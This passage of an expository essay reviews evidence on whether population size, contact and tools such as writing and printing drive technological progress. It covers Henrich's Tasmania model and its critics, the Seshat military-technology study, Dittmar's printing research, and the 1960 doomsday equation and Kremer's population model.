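Changes in the brain could explain the long stasis and later rise, but many archaeologists have looked to population instead. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model in which the number of people who learn from one another determines whether a skill improves or decays.

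Suppose that N people make fishing nets with varying skill, and that every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Learning is imperfect, so a typical copy falls short of the expert's skill by an amount α. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so a few learners surpass the expert through a lucky error or an experiment that works. The next learners copy the best of these, and so on. The average skill changes in each round by

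Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where z is the average skill and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich assumed for the copies. The first term always pulls skill down. The second pushes it up, because a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptionally good copy. The two balance when the number of learners is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The skill decays in groups smaller than that minimum. The minimum size rises steeply with the ratio α/β, which measures how hard the skill is to copy.

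| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change per round with 4,000 learners | Change per round with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +2.9β | +1.5β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

If the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the easiest skill in the table improves more slowly, and the middle one starts to decay. People eventually settle for a simpler technique that a group of their size can maintain.

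Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which the economist Michael Kremer also included in his comparison of isolated regions. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanian toolkit that Europeans recorded had only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Excavations at Rocky Cape found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones vanished from sites all over the island at around the same time. Stone tools became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that simple skills can improve while harder ones decay.

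Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up things that weren't worth the effort in their cold maritime climate. Henrich answered by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which lies farther south and offered similar prey. But its people used nets, barbed spears and bows, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. This makes climate a poor explanation for the whole pattern, but comparing only two places can't separate the effect of population size from the effect of contact.

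### The dispute over Tasmania and population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and Henrich's reading of the Tasmanian record. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making a bone point involves breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than weaving a basket or building a seaworthy bark canoe. The Tasmanians continued to make baskets and canoes after they stopped making bone points. If the hardest skills were lost first, as in the model, the canoes should have disappeared before the bone points.

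Part of this disagreement is about the facts. Henrich describes the same canoes as crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming. It is also uncertain whether the islanders ever fished, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that it would be equally puzzling if the islanders had never fished. That is a reasonable defence of the model, which also predicts that a small group will fail to develop hard skills. But if they never fished, the model would lose its most striking example of a skill that disappeared. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would measure α and β for different tools, which would help to settle whether bone points were hard to copy. Without such measurements, both sides rely largely on their impressions of how difficult a skill is.

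The model also assumes that everyone finds and copies the most skilled person. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) simulated other ways of learning. When people copied whatever most others did, population size had no effect on skill. When they copied someone at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues later found that it also had no effect when children learned only from a parent. Several ethnographic studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly this way.

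Henrich anticipated part of the objection in his original paper. He let a share p of learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents. This multiplies the change in skill by p, so progress slows but the minimum group size stays the same. However, his formula gives no change if everyone copies their parents, so it assumes that skills pass from parent to child without any average loss. If skills also decay when children copy their parents, those who copy the expert have to make up for that loss too.

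Vaesen and colleagues add that a group with fewer gifted members need not adopt simpler technology. Suppose disease strikes a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets, and the survivors, now less skilled, catch only 90. In Henrich's model, they switch to something simpler, such as hand lines. They might instead practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch because there are fewer people to feed.

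### Comparisons between societies

If population matters, larger societies should have more complex tools. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested this on the fishing and shellfishing gear that ten Pacific island groups used around the time of early European contact. They scored tools by their working parts. In examples given by the science writer Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with small populations had less complicated gear. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar relationship in 40 farming and herding societies.

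Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. In all but these two, population size made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for other factors, and four of the other six linked complexity only to environmental risk. Even the two positive results could have another cause, because larger societies tend to have specialists, who master a few hard tasks through long practice, and neither study controlled for this. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, argues that the Oceanic data don't support Henrich's model at all.

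Kline and Boyd's reply to at least some of the negative findings is that two earlier tests used continental peoples, for whom the researchers had no contact rates. A small band that often meets its neighbours can learn from many more people than it contains, so its head count understates N. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that a group's effective size can also be much smaller than its head count if many learners copy one person. These points defend the hypothesis but also make it harder to refute, because any counterexample may reflect contact that nobody measured.

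Population estimates for the distant past are no more reliable. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a revised version of Henrich's model to explain why more complex tools and symbolic objects appeared at different times in different regions. They inferred past populations from genetic data and found that these roughly matched the differences in timing. Vaesen and colleagues point to newer genetic estimates, in which populations were shrinking during the African transition, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and were at a historic low during the European one. Whether the evidence supports the hypothesis therefore depends on which population estimates are used.

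### Experiments with group size

Maxime Derex and colleagues set group size themselves in a 2013 laboratory experiment published in *Nature*, in which people played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players learned from one another how to make a simple item (an arrowhead) and a more complex one (a fishing net). In larger groups, know-how deteriorated less, players improved on it more often, and both skills were more likely to survive.

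This experiment is the cleanest evidence that group size can have the effect Henrich described, since the experimenters chose the sizes and so ruled out climate, trade and specialists as explanations. But players could learn from anyone in their group, and critics of Henrich's model doubt that people in small societies usually learn this way. The largest group had 16 members and played for a short time, so the result can't show how much difference a thousand extra people would make over many generations.

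Contact can also help by bringing different techniques together. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* cites experiments in which groups combined separately developed techniques into useful new ones, so existing know-how contributed directly to new know-how.

### Military technology over 10,000 years

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, tested several explanations together on a much larger scale. They used Seshat, a databank of history and archaeology, to follow 373 societies in 35 areas around the world over almost 10,000 years. For each century, they recorded whether a society used each of 46 military technologies and combined the answers into a single score. They tested which conditions predicted the score a century later. The table lists the predictors in their best model, apart from the earlier score itself, with effects in standardised units so that they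 can be compared.

| Predictor | How the researchers measured it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | presence of ironworking and mounted warfare | 0.047 |
| World population | logarithm of the global total | 0.039 |
| Cultural similarity | closeness of the society's language to others | 0.037 |
| Connection | nearness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia | 0.027 |
| Farming | yield per hectare of the main staple crop | 0.020 |

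The effect of farming did not hold in every robustness test. More surprisingly, a society's own size had no consistent effect, and neither did a combined measure of its information systems, governance, infrastructure and money. Better tools for recording and sharing information within a state apparently did little for its weapons. However, the study measured the use of technologies, whether a society had invented them or adopted them from others, and a state without good records could still copy a neighbour's weapons. Arabia, for example, adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, when its societies were still fairly small but increasingly connected by trade to the Roman and Persian empires.

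World population is also a weaker test than it looks, because it has the same value for all 35 areas in any century and rose over most of the period. Anything else that rose worldwide could produce a similar result. Turchin and colleagues accept that another variable might predict technology better, and they treat their causal conclusions as provisional.

The score rose in most areas, but some technologies disappeared from a region for a time. Researchers have also blamed a fall in population for the abandonment of the bow and arrow in northern Europe towards the end of the last ice age. Specialization may make such losses more likely. In the model in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, dividing a population into guilds can increase the number of tools it has, but fewer people then know how to make each one.

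The most basic skills seem to have been less likely to be lost. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African Oldowan sites and found no gap long enough, relative to the others, to suggest that people had lost the ability to make stone tools. The method can miss a loss that was too brief to leave an unusually long gap, or one that affected only part of the continent.

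### How existing know-how feeds new know-how

Turchin and colleagues took one of their hypotheses from Kremer and the political scientist Rein Taagepera:

dT/dt = k·N·T

T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. Existing technology and additional people both help produce more technology. With a constant population, technology grows exponentially. If technology also raises the population in proportion, growth becomes hyperbolic, with a scale effect of 1.

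The Seshat results support parts of this. A society's earlier score was by far the strongest predictor of its later one, but much of that is persistence, since an army that had swords in one century usually still had them in the next. The effect of iron and cavalry is better evidence of feedback, because it remained when the researchers removed metals and animals from the military score. Ironworking supplied material for many other weapons. But mounted archers gave their neighbours an urgent reason to adopt armour and build walls, so rivalry may explain part of the effect.

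After the fourth millennium BCE, the leading regions' scores rose almost linearly, without the acceleration that the equation predicts. A linear rise means a falling growth rate, but the score is a poor guide to growth rates because it is built from a fixed list of 46 items. Once a society has adopted most of them, its score can't rise much further, even if its inventors are working faster than ever.

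Henrich's model also assumes that more people produce more improvement, but it makes a different prediction. Its rate of change depends on the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount, about 0.69β, to the change per round. The change doesn't depend directly on existing skill, so know-how can speed up its own growth only by increasing the number of learners. If z is the logarithm of a technology's productivity, and population grows in proportion to that productivity, the model produces double-exponential growth but no finite-time singularity. If z measures productivity directly, growth is slower still.

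Turchin and colleagues found that population matters, but their regression used the logarithm of world population, so it doesn't establish the proportional effect in the Taagepera–Kremer equation. To tell a proportional effect from a logarithmic one, researchers would need to know whether a tenfold larger population improves its technology ten times as fast or only somewhat faster. Ten island groups and a few dozen stone-tool sequences are too few to answer that, and the Seshat score's maximum is too low.

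## What writing, printing and access to knowledge did to invention

It is unclear from archaeology and the Seshat databank how much tools for thought contributed to progress, because population, trade and metalworking grew alongside them. The evidence is better for writing, printing and early computer networks, because some people got these before others and researchers can compare the two groups. Such tools can help inventors by storing knowledge outside the brain, making copies cheaper, providing better notation, speeding up calculation, or putting more minds in contact. A single tool, such as a printed table of interest payments, can do several of these things at once, so their effects are hard to measure separately.

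### One-time gains and compounding

A tool can raise the rate of discovery once without making it keep rising. Suppose a community of researchers makes 100 discoveries a year and a new tool raises this to 120. If the tool has no other effect, the researchers will still be making 120 a year a century later.

The gain compounds if the tool also helps people make its successor. Suppose each new tool raises output by 20%, and the first successor takes as much work as 2,400 discoveries. At 120 discoveries a year, it takes 20 years. Output then rises to 144 discoveries a year. If every later tool takes the same amount of work, the next one arrives after 16.7 years, and each wait is a sixth shorter than the one before, so all the waits add up to 120 years. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of 1. But if each tool takes 20% more work than the last, the added difficulty cancels the added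 output, so a new tool arrives every 20 years and growth is exponential.

| Discoveries per year | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Each successor takes 20% more work | 120 | 173 | 299 |
| Each successor takes the same work | 120 | 173 | 1,284 |

Output is the same in all three cases for the first 20 years, so even a very precise measurement of the initial gain can't show whether it will compound. That also requires knowing whether the next tool came sooner.

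### Writing and literacy

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that alphabetic writing changed how the ancient Greeks thought. People without writing gradually adjust their stories about the past to suit the present, and nobody can check the older version. Readers can compare two written accounts and notice that they disagree. Goody and Watt thought this encouraged scepticism, formal logic and the separation of history from myth.

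This is hard to test on individuals, because most people who can read have also been to school. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found an exception among the Vai of Liberia, whom they describe in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai have their own script, which they usually learn from friends or relatives and use for letters and records. Some Vai learned Arabic to study the Qur'an, some learned English at school, and others couldn't read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare literate people who had never been to school with schooled and illiterate neighbours.

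*The Psychology of Literacy* found no general improvement in reasoning or memory from knowing the Vai script. Schooling had more effect, especially on how well people explained their answers. Vai readers did better at tasks that resembled what they did with the script, such as explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it. People who had memorised the Qur'an did better at recalling a growing list of words in order.

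These results count against the idea that literacy by itself makes people better thinkers, but not against the usefulness of writing for storage. A ledger helps a merchant keep track of debts even if the merchant's memory is no better. Goody and Watt's argument was also partly about what a whole society can do with several centuries of records, and tests on individuals can't settle that. Some modern evidence suggests that storage matters for research. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) cites a finding that scientists are more likely to build on biological materials once somebody has deposited them in a central collection.

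### Notation and calculation

A good notation can make a problem easier even for someone who already has all the facts. In an essay on the website Cognitive Medium, a theoretical physicist discusses the motion of a particle along a line. Textbooks express the conservation of its energy as

½mv² + U(x) = constant

where m is the particle's mass, v its speed and U(x) its potential energy at position x. The formula is compact, but the reader has to work out how the particle will move. The physicist instead pictures the energy as a surface, on which the possible motions are visible at once, and says that colleagues do the same but rarely put such pictures in papers or lectures. Static pages are poorly suited to them, so each expert tends to reinvent the picture privately. For projectiles, which call for a different picture, the physicist built a program that shows a whole fan of possible paths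 at once, and used it to attack a problem that the physicist hadn't previously known how to solve. It is a plausible example of a tool helping with discovery, but the essay doesn't measure how often this happens or how much time it saves.

The gains from faster calculation are easier to see in trade. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, describes the textbooks and handbooks that European printers sold to merchants. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the earliest known printed mathematics text, was for young people who planned to go into commerce. Hundreds of similar books followed by 1550, with exercises on currency conversion, interest and the division of profits. Some had tables of ready-made results. To work out what a loan at 7% would grow to in 15 years, a merchant had to multiply fifteen times without a table, but only once after looking up a number in one.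 The long calculation had to be done only once for all the book's readers.

Logarithms, which John Napier published in 1614, did something similar for multiplication in general by replacing it with addition and table lookups. Johannes Kepler used them to prepare his planetary tables of 1627. One tool for calculation thus helped to produce another, as the compounding argument requires, but a single example can't show whether such cases were becoming more common.

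### Book production before and after printing

Before printing, each new copy of a book took about as much labour as the last. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated how many books Western Europe produced over thirteen centuries. The table gives their rounded figures and the implied growth rates.

| Century | Books produced | Growth per year since the previous century |
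|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | – |
| 7th | 11,000 | −0.2% |
| 8th | 44,000 | 1.4% |
| 9th | 202,000 | 1.5% |
| 10th | 137,000 | −0.4% |
| 11th | 212,000 | 0.4% |
| 12th | 769,000 | 1.3% |
| 13th | 1.8 million | 0.8% |
| 14th | 2.7 million | 0.4% |
| 15th | 17.6 million (12.6 million of them printed) | 1.9% |
| 16th | 217 million | 2.5% |
| 17th | 532 million | 0.9% |
| 18th | 984 million | 0.6% |

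The number of books in Europe grew by an average of about 0.7% a year from the sixth century to the fourteenth. Growth rose to 2.2% over the two centuries in which printing arrived and spread, then fell back to 0.8%. By then Europe had far more books than the medieval trend would have produced, but their number was again growing at nearly the old rate. This looks much more like a one-time gain than a compounding one.

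Book prices followed a similar path. Dutch data that Dittmar cites show the real price of a book falling by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, or about 2% a year. The price then took three centuries to halve again, a fall of a little over 0.2% a year. Printing technology hardly changed during those centuries.

According to Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*, the series counts manuscripts one by one but printed books by title or edition, so the number of printed copies depends on assumptions about print runs. The medieval figures also do not track copying technology. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* reports that Buringh and van Zanden attribute most of the variation before the press to causes other than innovation. Output grew by 1.5% a year between the eighth and ninth centuries without anything like a printing press. Buringh and van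 Zanden think higher literacy probably contributed to the increase after 1450 too, along with lower prices.

The number of books also doesn't measure the number of discoveries. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that printing transformed science. According to the reading notes on A Working Library, she argued that printing had changed the data available to every reader. Printing could therefore have contributed to Copernicus's breakthrough, even though astronomers had few new observations until half a century after his death in 1543. She also pointed out that sixteenth-century scholars first reproduced ancient achievements in astronomy, mapping and chronology and then quickly surpassed them. Scholars who could consult many old works together could more easily find their errors and combine their ideas.

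Eisenstein's critics doubt that printed books were as dependable as her account requires. According to Stallybrass, the historian Adrian Johns argued that printed texts were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts and that printers often sold short runs to narrow groups of buyers. If so, printing would have had less effect on scholarship, though unreliable copies can still spread an idea. The order of events fits Eisenstein's account, but scholars were also benefiting from new universities, trade and voyages.

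### Cities that adopted printing early

To isolate the effect of the press, Dittmar compared population growth in European cities where printers had set up by 1500 with growth in other cities. Printers had reached 205 cities by then, about 11% of those in his main source. He allowed for each city's initial size, universities, ports, rivers, political status and property rights. He used population as a measure of economic success because deaths exceeded births in most cities of the time, so they could grow only by attracting migrants, who went where they could earn more.

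Early-printing cities had no clear advantage between 1400 and 1500. Over the next century, they grew by 0.19 log points more than similar cities without an early press, making them about 21% larger. In a smaller group of cities with figures for every century, the difference was 0.34 log points, or about 40%.

Printers may have chosen cities that were about to prosper for other reasons, so Dittmar needed something that influenced whether a city got a press but had no other effect on its growth. He used the city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg developed the technology around 1450. Casting movable type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret. Most early printers had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices, so the craft spread outwards from Mainz. Distance from Mainz had no significant relationship with city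 growth before printing, but closer cities grew faster afterwards.

This method gave an estimated effect of 0.58 log points, or 79% more population by 1600, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's size.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance from Mainz can support this inference. By 1480, more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries had presses, so it is hard to see why a city far from Mainz would still have lacked access to printing in 1500. Zhao also simulated an outcome that depended only on distance from one random point, then tested whether it appeared to depend on distance from another. In 94% of 100,000 trials, distance from the second point was statistically significant even though it had no effect on the outcome. This can happen because places near each other tend to be alike, so an outcome can correlate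 with distance from almost any place, including places that did not affect it.

Dittmar had tried a check of this kind. When he measured distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead of Mainz, he found no significant effect of printing. This is reassuring, but the estimates are so imprecise that these five results only partly answer Zhao's objection. The estimates of 21% to 40% are safer to rely on because they don't use distance, although something else may have favoured the same cities after 1500.

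Nearly all the benefit went to ports. Between 1500 and 1600, ports that adopted printing early grew by 1.39 log points more than ports without presses, which would make them about four times as large if they had started at the same size. In other cities the advantage was only 0.10 log points, which Dittmar couldn't distinguish from zero. Only 16 of the ports had early presses, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but the pattern fits his explanation that merchants in long-distance trade had the most use for printed arithmetic, price lists and instruction in bookkeeping.

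So the study gives better evidence that printing spread commercial skills than that it sped up invention. Some of the growth may also have come at the expense of other cities, although Dittmar found evidence against this. He notes that other economists have found no rise in productivity or income per person across whole economies. Printing also helped spread the religious conflicts that devastated many cities in Germany and the Netherlands.

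### When scientists lose or gain access

The First World War provides a more direct test because the output measured is research. When it began, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. Journals arrived late, conferences stopped, and Allied scientists prolonged the split with a boycott after the war. Iaria and colleagues examined papers in 160 leading journals and found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to domestic work.

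Scientists continued to cite enemy papers from before the war, which suggests that they left out newer ones because they hadn't seen them, not because they refused to cite enemy research. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike, even outside chemistry, the field with the closest links to weapons research.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had depended on the best foreign research with fields that had depended on research at home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the countries that became the Central Powers, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, who had depended heavily on enemy research, lost an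 estimated 55% of their output relative to a field that relied only on leading work from home.

Losing access to the top 1% of papers did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%, and the most productive scientists lost the most. Scientists who had relied on foreign work also produced fewer papers worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific words of the kind that later appeared in American patents, such as "magnetron", which went on to appear in patents thousands of times.

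The war could have harmed these scientists in other ways, but the results held up when the researchers left out chemists, allowed for each country's war deaths, and compared fields within the same camp in the same year. Scientists who depended on foreign research were also no more likely to die. These checks make the study the best evidence here that existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. However, it shows the effect of losing access, and gaining access may not have an equal and opposite effect.

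Another wartime change made science books cheaper. In 1942, the United States allowed American publishers to reprint German-owned science books without the copyright holders' permission. The economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared citations to these books with citations to similar Swiss books, which the programme didn't cover. A 10% lower price was associated with roughly 40% more citations, and much of the increase came from scientists at less wealthy institutions. Citations are evidence that people used the books, but they don't measure how much more those people discovered in total.

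Computer networks made it easier for researchers to contact each other. Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb studied BITNET, an early network that began to link American universities in 1981. They compared joint papers between pairs of universities before and after both had connected. In seven engineering journals, collaboration rose by about 40% on average. Middle-ranking universities gained the most, mainly by working with top-ranking ones nearby. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that know-how improves faster in larger groups, although researchers who wrote more papers with partners elsewhere may have written fewer with colleagues at their own university.

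### Whether the gains compounded

Cities that adopted printing early kept growing faster than their neighbours, but by a smaller margin each century. In Dittmar's main estimates, they were ahead by 21% in 1600, 30% in 1700 and 35% in 1800. Their extra growth fell from about 0.19 percentage points a year in the first century to 0.07 in the second and 0.04 in the third. The samples differ slightly between periods, but the drop is large.

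Another explanation for the drop is that the other cities caught up. The secret of casting type gradually leaked out, and Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, counts printing firms in more than 300 cities by 1600. As presses spread, fewer cities without one were left for comparison. Ideas also travel, so a discovery in Venice could help an inventor in a town without a press. Comparing the two places leaves out any benefit they share, and the benefits of a growing stock of knowledge are largely shared. A study of cities could therefore miss compounding across Europe as a whole.

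The record of printing avoids this problem and shows little sign of compounding. The first known printed instructions for casting type date from 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg's breakthrough. Printers had learned the craft by working alongside other printers, and other industrial techniques also spread mainly with skilled workers. The output of new manuals for merchants grew quickly at first, but its growth had settled at about 1% a year by the late sixteenth century.

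The wartime study comes closer to finding feedback. If lost discoveries lead to further lost discoveries, scientists who were cut off should stay behind even after contact resumes. Those who had relied on enemy research did stay behind until 1930, although the two camps' research had begun to converge again in the 1920s. This doesn't show that they fell further behind over time, and the gap may have lasted for other reasons. Contact may not have fully recovered, and laboratories may have lost students or funding in the meantime.

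Better access can also create new work. Iaria and colleagues note that scientists can now obtain papers cheaply but must find the important ones among the millions published each year, and that they need longer training and larger teams to reach the frontier. In the earlier example, the next discovery would then take more work than the last. Whether the feedback produced steady or accelerating growth depends on how fast that work grew compared with researchers' ability to do it, and none of these comparisons measured both.

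## Population and world output since the Stone Age

World population and output reflect the net effect of discoveries getting harder and researchers getting better equipped. Estimates of both go back to the Stone Age, and a simple curve fits them surprisingly well, which has made them the best-known statistical evidence for acceleration.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, questioned a standard assumption about animal populations. Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. The three researchers, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, thought people might be different because they can communicate. As more people join forces, humanity comes to act like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population could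 grow faster. They assumed that

growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

where N is world population and a and k are constants. The exponent 1/k is the scale effect B.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The estimates typically missed this curve by about 7%. Since k was 0.990, B was 1.01, and population was almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left before the curve became infinite.

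The point 87% of the way through 2026 falls on about 13 November, a Friday. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster supposedly picked the exact day as a joke, because it was his birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so it could not identify a day. The paper claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

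The table checks the equation against the population figures that Roodman compiled, which for these years come mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 9% above the equation |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.00 | 13% above |
| 1993 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 1% above |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 12% below |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.62 | 67% below |

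For 2020 the equation gives 26.6 billion, while the actual population was only about 1% larger than the year before.

People date the equation's failure differently because population growth fell below the required rate long before population itself fell below the predicted level. The equation required growth of 1.9% a year in 1974 and 2.9% in 1993. Actual growth was already slightly too slow in 1974, and by 1993 it had fallen to 1.5%. But by the mid-1970s population was so far above the curve that the curve took two decades to catch up. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the curve in 1994, while Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000.

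UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. But by then the growth rate had already stopped rising with population, so the equation's accuracy in forecasting total population was poor evidence that growth was still accelerating.

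UA.News, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says that population growth did not continue to accelerate, and TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* puts the world total at about 8.3 billion. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted people to prevent the doomsday they predicted by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. In the United Nations projections that Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) cites, population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) adds that it then falls slightly, to about 10.2 billion by the end of the century.

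### Kremer's explanation and his million-year series

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the pattern an economic explanation and traced it back to one million BCE. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, summarises the explanation's two assumptions: more people have more ideas, and better technology allows more people to live. The second assumption describes a Malthusian economy, in which population grows with output and income per person stays near subsistence.

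A simple version shows how these assumptions produce hyperbolic growth. Let output be

Y = A × N^α

where A is technology and N is population. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each additional person adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A ÷ N^(1−α). If it always returns to subsistence, population must rise along with technology. With α at two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. If technology improves at the rate g × N, as in the Taagepera–Kremer equation that Turchin and colleagues tested, population grows at

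growth rate of N = g × N ÷ (1 − α)

and B is exactly 1. Tools for thought have no special role in this model.

Kremer took his earliest population figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, and those from 10,000 BCE to 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman uses the same sources up to 1400, and the growth rates below come from his table. If growth is proportional to population, the last column should be constant.

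| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million–300,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.004% | 1.1% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 | 0.06% | 11.5% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| 1–1000 | 168 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.10% | 0.4% |
| 1500–1820 | 438 | 0.27% | 0.6% |
| 1820–1900 | 1,042 | 0.51% | 0.5% |
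| 1900–1950 | 1,563 | 0.97% | 0.6% |
| 1950–1970 | 2,528 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 2000–2019 | 6,077 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Between the first row and the period 1950–70, population rose about 20,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,000-fold. Those two rows alone would give a B of about 0.9. The last column stays between 0.3% and 0.8% for nearly two thousand years, while population grew fifteenfold. Proportional growth is a good rough description of that period but is much less accurate for earlier ones. Population grew far faster between 5000 and 1000 BCE than proportional growth would predict, and growth in the first thousand years CE was less than half as fast as in the thousand years before, although there were over three times as many people.

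Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for the data up to 1960, with a standard error (the typical size of the statistical error) of 0.11. Another version gave 1.03. DeLong (1998) summarizes Kremer's result as showing that growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950.

Separate evidence supports the assumption that people stayed poor. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that those with better land and technology had larger populations but were not significantly richer. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes thousands of years in which living standards seem to have risen very little, followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries. The assumption therefore fails for the most recent part of the series, when extra output no longer led to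 a larger population.

### The comparison of isolated regions

A series for the whole world is only one history, so anything else that rose worldwide could explain the result, as in the Seshat study. Kremer therefore compared regions that lost contact with each other when rising seas covered the land bridges between them at the end of the last ice age. Their inhabitants could hardly learn from one another until European voyages began around 1500.

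Eurasia and Africa together had the most land and presumably the most people at the start. By 1500 they had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, with farming, cities and in some places writing. Mainland Australia came third, and its people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had a much smaller set of tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is far smaller than Tasmania, died out.

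If size had nothing to do with technology, the chance of five regions falling into exactly this order would be 1 in 120. The comparison also removes the passage of time as a rival explanation for the world series. All the regions had the same ten thousand years, so time can't explain why some ended up with better technology than others.

But a larger region has advantages besides a larger population. It is likely to contain more plants and animals that people can domesticate, and a wider range of climates and materials. Its shape may matter too. Roodman cites Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's long north-south axis put ecological barriers in the way of inventions, so that sub-Saharan Africa was long isolated from Eurasia. If that is right, ideas did not spread freely across the largest of the five regions. And on Flinders Island, a tiny population could have died out through bad luck,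 whatever its technology.

The ranking also can't be used to choose between Henrich's logarithmic model and Kremer's proportional one, because larger regions would come out ahead in both. Separate population histories for each region could help. Roodman considered this but gave up, because McEvedy and Jones provide only seven estimates for the Americas before European contact, and Eurasia is so large that its series looks much like the world's.

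### How much of ancient output is population

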